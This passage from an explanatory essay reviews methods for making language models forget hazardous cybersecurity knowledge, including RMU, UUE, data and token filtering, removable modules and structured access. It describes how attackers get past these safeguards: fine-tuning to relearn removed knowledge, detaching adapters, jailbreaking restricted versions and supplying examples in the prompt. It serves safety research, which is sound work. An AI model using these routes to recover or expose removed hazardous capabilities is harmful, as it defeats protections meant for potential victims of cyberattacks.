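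Li and colleagues conclude that RMU can't prevent relearning, although they ran the experiment with the first release of the benchmark and its unlearning method, CUT. The conclusion is probably right, since both methods work by enlarging activations. The experiment doesn't clearly show whether the knowledge was still hidden in the model, because the forget set is full of hacking material and Mistral may have either recovered what it knew before or learned the subject again. An attacker with the weights gets a useful model either way. Later researchers have repeatedly recovered knowledge from unlearned models, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no current method reliably achieves true forgetting.

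Li and colleagues reply that this case lies outside their threat model. They assume an attacker can send requests and fine-tune the model through the company's service but never has the weights. The company can always run unlearning after the last round of training.

That is a fair answer to the relearning experiment, but it weakens the original claim. Unlearning now only has to keep the knowledge out of reach of people sending requests, rather than erase it. The paper's evidence for that is the linear probes and an attack on two prompts.

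### Unlearning just before release

A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would have to repeat the unlearning for each customised version. Li and colleagues had to tune RMU for each model, and they didn't test whether the same settings still work after a customer fine-tunes the model. Repeating the unlearning might also remove much of what the model had learned from legitimate training, such as training on a security firm's own bug reports.

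Open models, which anyone can download, are a bigger problem. An attacker who finds a closed model unhelpful can switch to a slightly less capable open one, so unlearning in closed models may only delay misuse. In 2025, *Deep Ignorance* put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones. Kimi K3, which completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks, is already available for download. Li and colleagues accept that their work won't address the risk if open models become as capable as closed ones.

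### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning dangerous material. The *Deep Ignorance* team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To build a filter, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from the WMDP biology forget set. Their strictest version dropped every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final training phase and restored those it judged harmless. The combined filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

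The team then attacked the models by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the biology forget set. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Li and colleagues objected to filtering because fine-tuning can undo it, an objection that now applies more strongly to unlearning.

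The results may not carry over to cybersecurity, which the researchers didn't test. They acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, since someone who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text, and cite WMDP's $200,000 cost as a sign of how expensive finding it might be. But the cybersecurity forget set came from an automated search of GitHub, which an attacker could repeat.

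A keyword filter for hacking would also catch a lot of ordinary programming documentation. Rathi and Radford's possible remedy is to filter individual tokens and keep the rest of the document. They tested this on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering may work less well for cybersecurity, because medicine has fairly distinctive vocabulary, while attack techniques share most of theirs with defence.

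### Null-space projection

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, try to make unlearning more precise. Their method, UUE, is built so that it can hardly change the activations for harmless text, whereas RMU penalises such changes.

UUE inserts a matrix U, called an adapter, after the MLP in several middle layers. The adapter multiplies each activation h by U. U starts as the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. Unlearning then adds a change E to U, so the output becomes (U + E)h.

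Protecting harmless text means keeping E·h close to zero for every activation h in the retain set. Wang and colleagues find the directions in which those activations have almost no component, known as the approximate null space, and allow E to respond only to them. Suppose activations have two entries and all the harmless ones look like (3, 0). E can then respond only to the second entry, so it leaves (3, 0) unchanged but can alter a hacking text's activation of (2, 1).

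Within those limits, E should disrupt the hacking texts as much as possible. For each token in these texts, the researchers compute an activation a that would make the model more confident in the original text, and then push the adapter's output towards the opposite, −a. They choose the E that minimises

Sum of ‖(U + E)h + a‖² over the forget tokens + λ‖E‖²

The number λ controls how strongly the method penalizes large changes. Once the values of a are known, a formula gives the best E without further training.

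If a hacking text has the activation (2, 0), E can't change it, because harmless text has activations in the same direction. This limit is built into the method and could easily apply to material that attackers and defenders share.

Wang and colleagues compared UUE with RMU on four models:

| Model | WMDP-Cyber, RMU (%) | WMDP-Cyber, UUE (%) | MMLU, RMU (%) | MMLU, UUE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
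| Phi-1.5B | 31.7 | 28.3 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | 30.4 | 33.8 | 42.4 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.3 | 22.9 | 57.2 | 59.0 |
| Yi-34B | 29.0 | 27.4 | 70.6 | 71.0 |

UUE removed more cybersecurity knowledge on every model except Zephyr, and it kept more general knowledge on all four. The Zephyr comparison is doubtful. When Li and colleagues ran RMU on Zephyr, the model scored 28.2 on WMDP-Cyber and 57.1 on MMLU, better than with UUE on both. The two teams may have measured MMLU differently, but a gap of almost 15 points between their RMU results suggests that Wang and colleagues used poor settings for RMU. Their RMU scores for Yi match Li and colleagues' scores on both tests, so the Yi comparison is fairer, and UUE's advantage on that model is small.

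Wang and colleagues didn't test whether further training brings the WMDP knowledge back. UUE also leaves the original weights intact, so removing the adapter restores the original model. That suits a company that wants to serve both versions, but it gives no protection if someone can download the model and remove the adapter.

### Fuzzing and the cost to defenders

Fuzzing is a hard case for any of these methods because attackers and maintainers need the same skills. Both have to write code that delivers inputs to the right part of a program, choose inputs that reach rarely used features, and work out from a crash what went wrong and how serious it is. Their work differs only once they understand the flaw, when the maintainer writes a fix and the attacker writes an exploit.

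Fuzzing was among the search terms for the cybersecurity forget set. A model that has lost its knowledge of fuzzing would be less help to someone looking for another bug like the one in io_uring, and an attacker with another tool could find that bug first.

Li and colleagues come close to accepting this point in an appendix. They write that biology, unlike most of cybersecurity, includes knowledge that is mainly offensive, such as the history of weapons programmes, which a model could lose without becoming much worse at helping develop countermeasures. They conclude that both sets of questions are useful for measuring risk, but that the biology set may be the most useful for reducing it through unlearning.

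One response is to remove only the harmful uses of a concept. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, pairs harmful and harmless examples of the same concept to test whether a method can do this. The goal is sensible when a request's purpose is clear from its wording, but a request for help with fuzzing an image library may read the same whether it comes from the library's maintainer or from someone planning to attack its users.

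Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested unlearning that has to preserve closely related skills. His method also restricts changes to a null space, but he calculates it from harmless queries matched to the harmful ones. The version that edits the weights directly kept at least 99.6 per cent accuracy on those harmless queries, but accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell only from 41.1 to 39.1 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4 to 31.5 per cent for Granite-4.2-3B. Counting only points above chance, Gemma lost about 12 per cent of its score and Granite about half, compared with roughly 80 per cent for the models Li and colleagues treated with RMU. These models are small and the method is different, but the results suggest that protecting defensive skills means leaving much of the targeted knowledge in place.

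### Structured access

Li and colleagues propose addressing the drawback for defenders through structured access, which reserves the full model for approved users. As a precedent, they cite OpenAI giving testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails.

This depends on "Know Your Customer" checks, in which the company verifies its customers' identities and intentions. Intent is harder to verify than identity, because a criminal can describe the same project as a professional penetration tester, and both may have real identity documents. Strict checks would also exclude some legitimate defenders. A volunteer who submits fixes from a personal email address, as with the io_uring patch, may have no employer to vouch for the work. Looser checks would let in more volunteers, but also more attackers with plausible stories.

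Offering different versions of a model can also be expensive if the company has to train each one separately. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose training one model with removable parts. During training, text on a sensitive subject always updates a small module for that subject and only sometimes updates the rest of the model. The company can then switch off the module for users who shouldn't have that knowledge. They built a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Producing five versions this way cost a fifth as much as training five models on filtered data, and the missing knowledge was harder to restore than knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning.

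The team trained the cybersecurity module on research papers and judged success by how well the model predicted such text. It is still unknown whether removing a module like this would make a model worse at attacking a network.

AI companies already use arrangements that resemble structured access. In 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions to a small group, and Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Neither arrangement is evidence that the company used unlearning. Researchers at Anthropic have worked on token-level filtering and the removable modules, but that doesn't show that its products use either. If a company relies on safeguards alone, the restricted version still contains the knowledge, and a successful jailbreak could expose it.

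### Models that can search the web and run tools

Removing knowledge from a model matters less if the model can look it up. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 new biology questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, so they could use information they had never learned.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, worked better. Models treated with it struggled to answer even when given the summary. RMU works on a similar principle and might offer the same protection, but the team didn't test it. None of the models withstood further training combined with the summaries.

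In cybersecurity, this protection could also hinder defenders, because a model that can't understand hacking text supplied by an attacker may also fail to understand a crash report or a piece of malware supplied by a defender. Filtering avoids this problem, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that companies could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. This structured access would work as long as other users couldn't find the same material online.

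Even a harmless example in the prompt can weaken the effect of unlearning. Ronchetti used unlearning to reduce the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 17.9 to 1.5 per cent. When he put one legitimate scientific example before each request, the unlearned model complied with 15.8 per cent and the original model with 37.4 per cent. Unlearning still cut compliance by more than half, but by a much smaller proportion than when the requests were made directly.

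*Deep Ignorance* points out that a model with a search tool may add little danger, because a person could run the same search. This argument is reasonable for questions whose answers can be read off a page, but less convincing for hacking, where a beginner may find a fuzzing manual and still not know how to apply it to a particular program. A capable model could read the manual, write the necessary code, run the fuzzer and learn from the crashes. The models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy range similarly ran their own experiments and built their own tools. Those abilities come largely from general programming and reasoning, which unlearning is supposed to leave intact.
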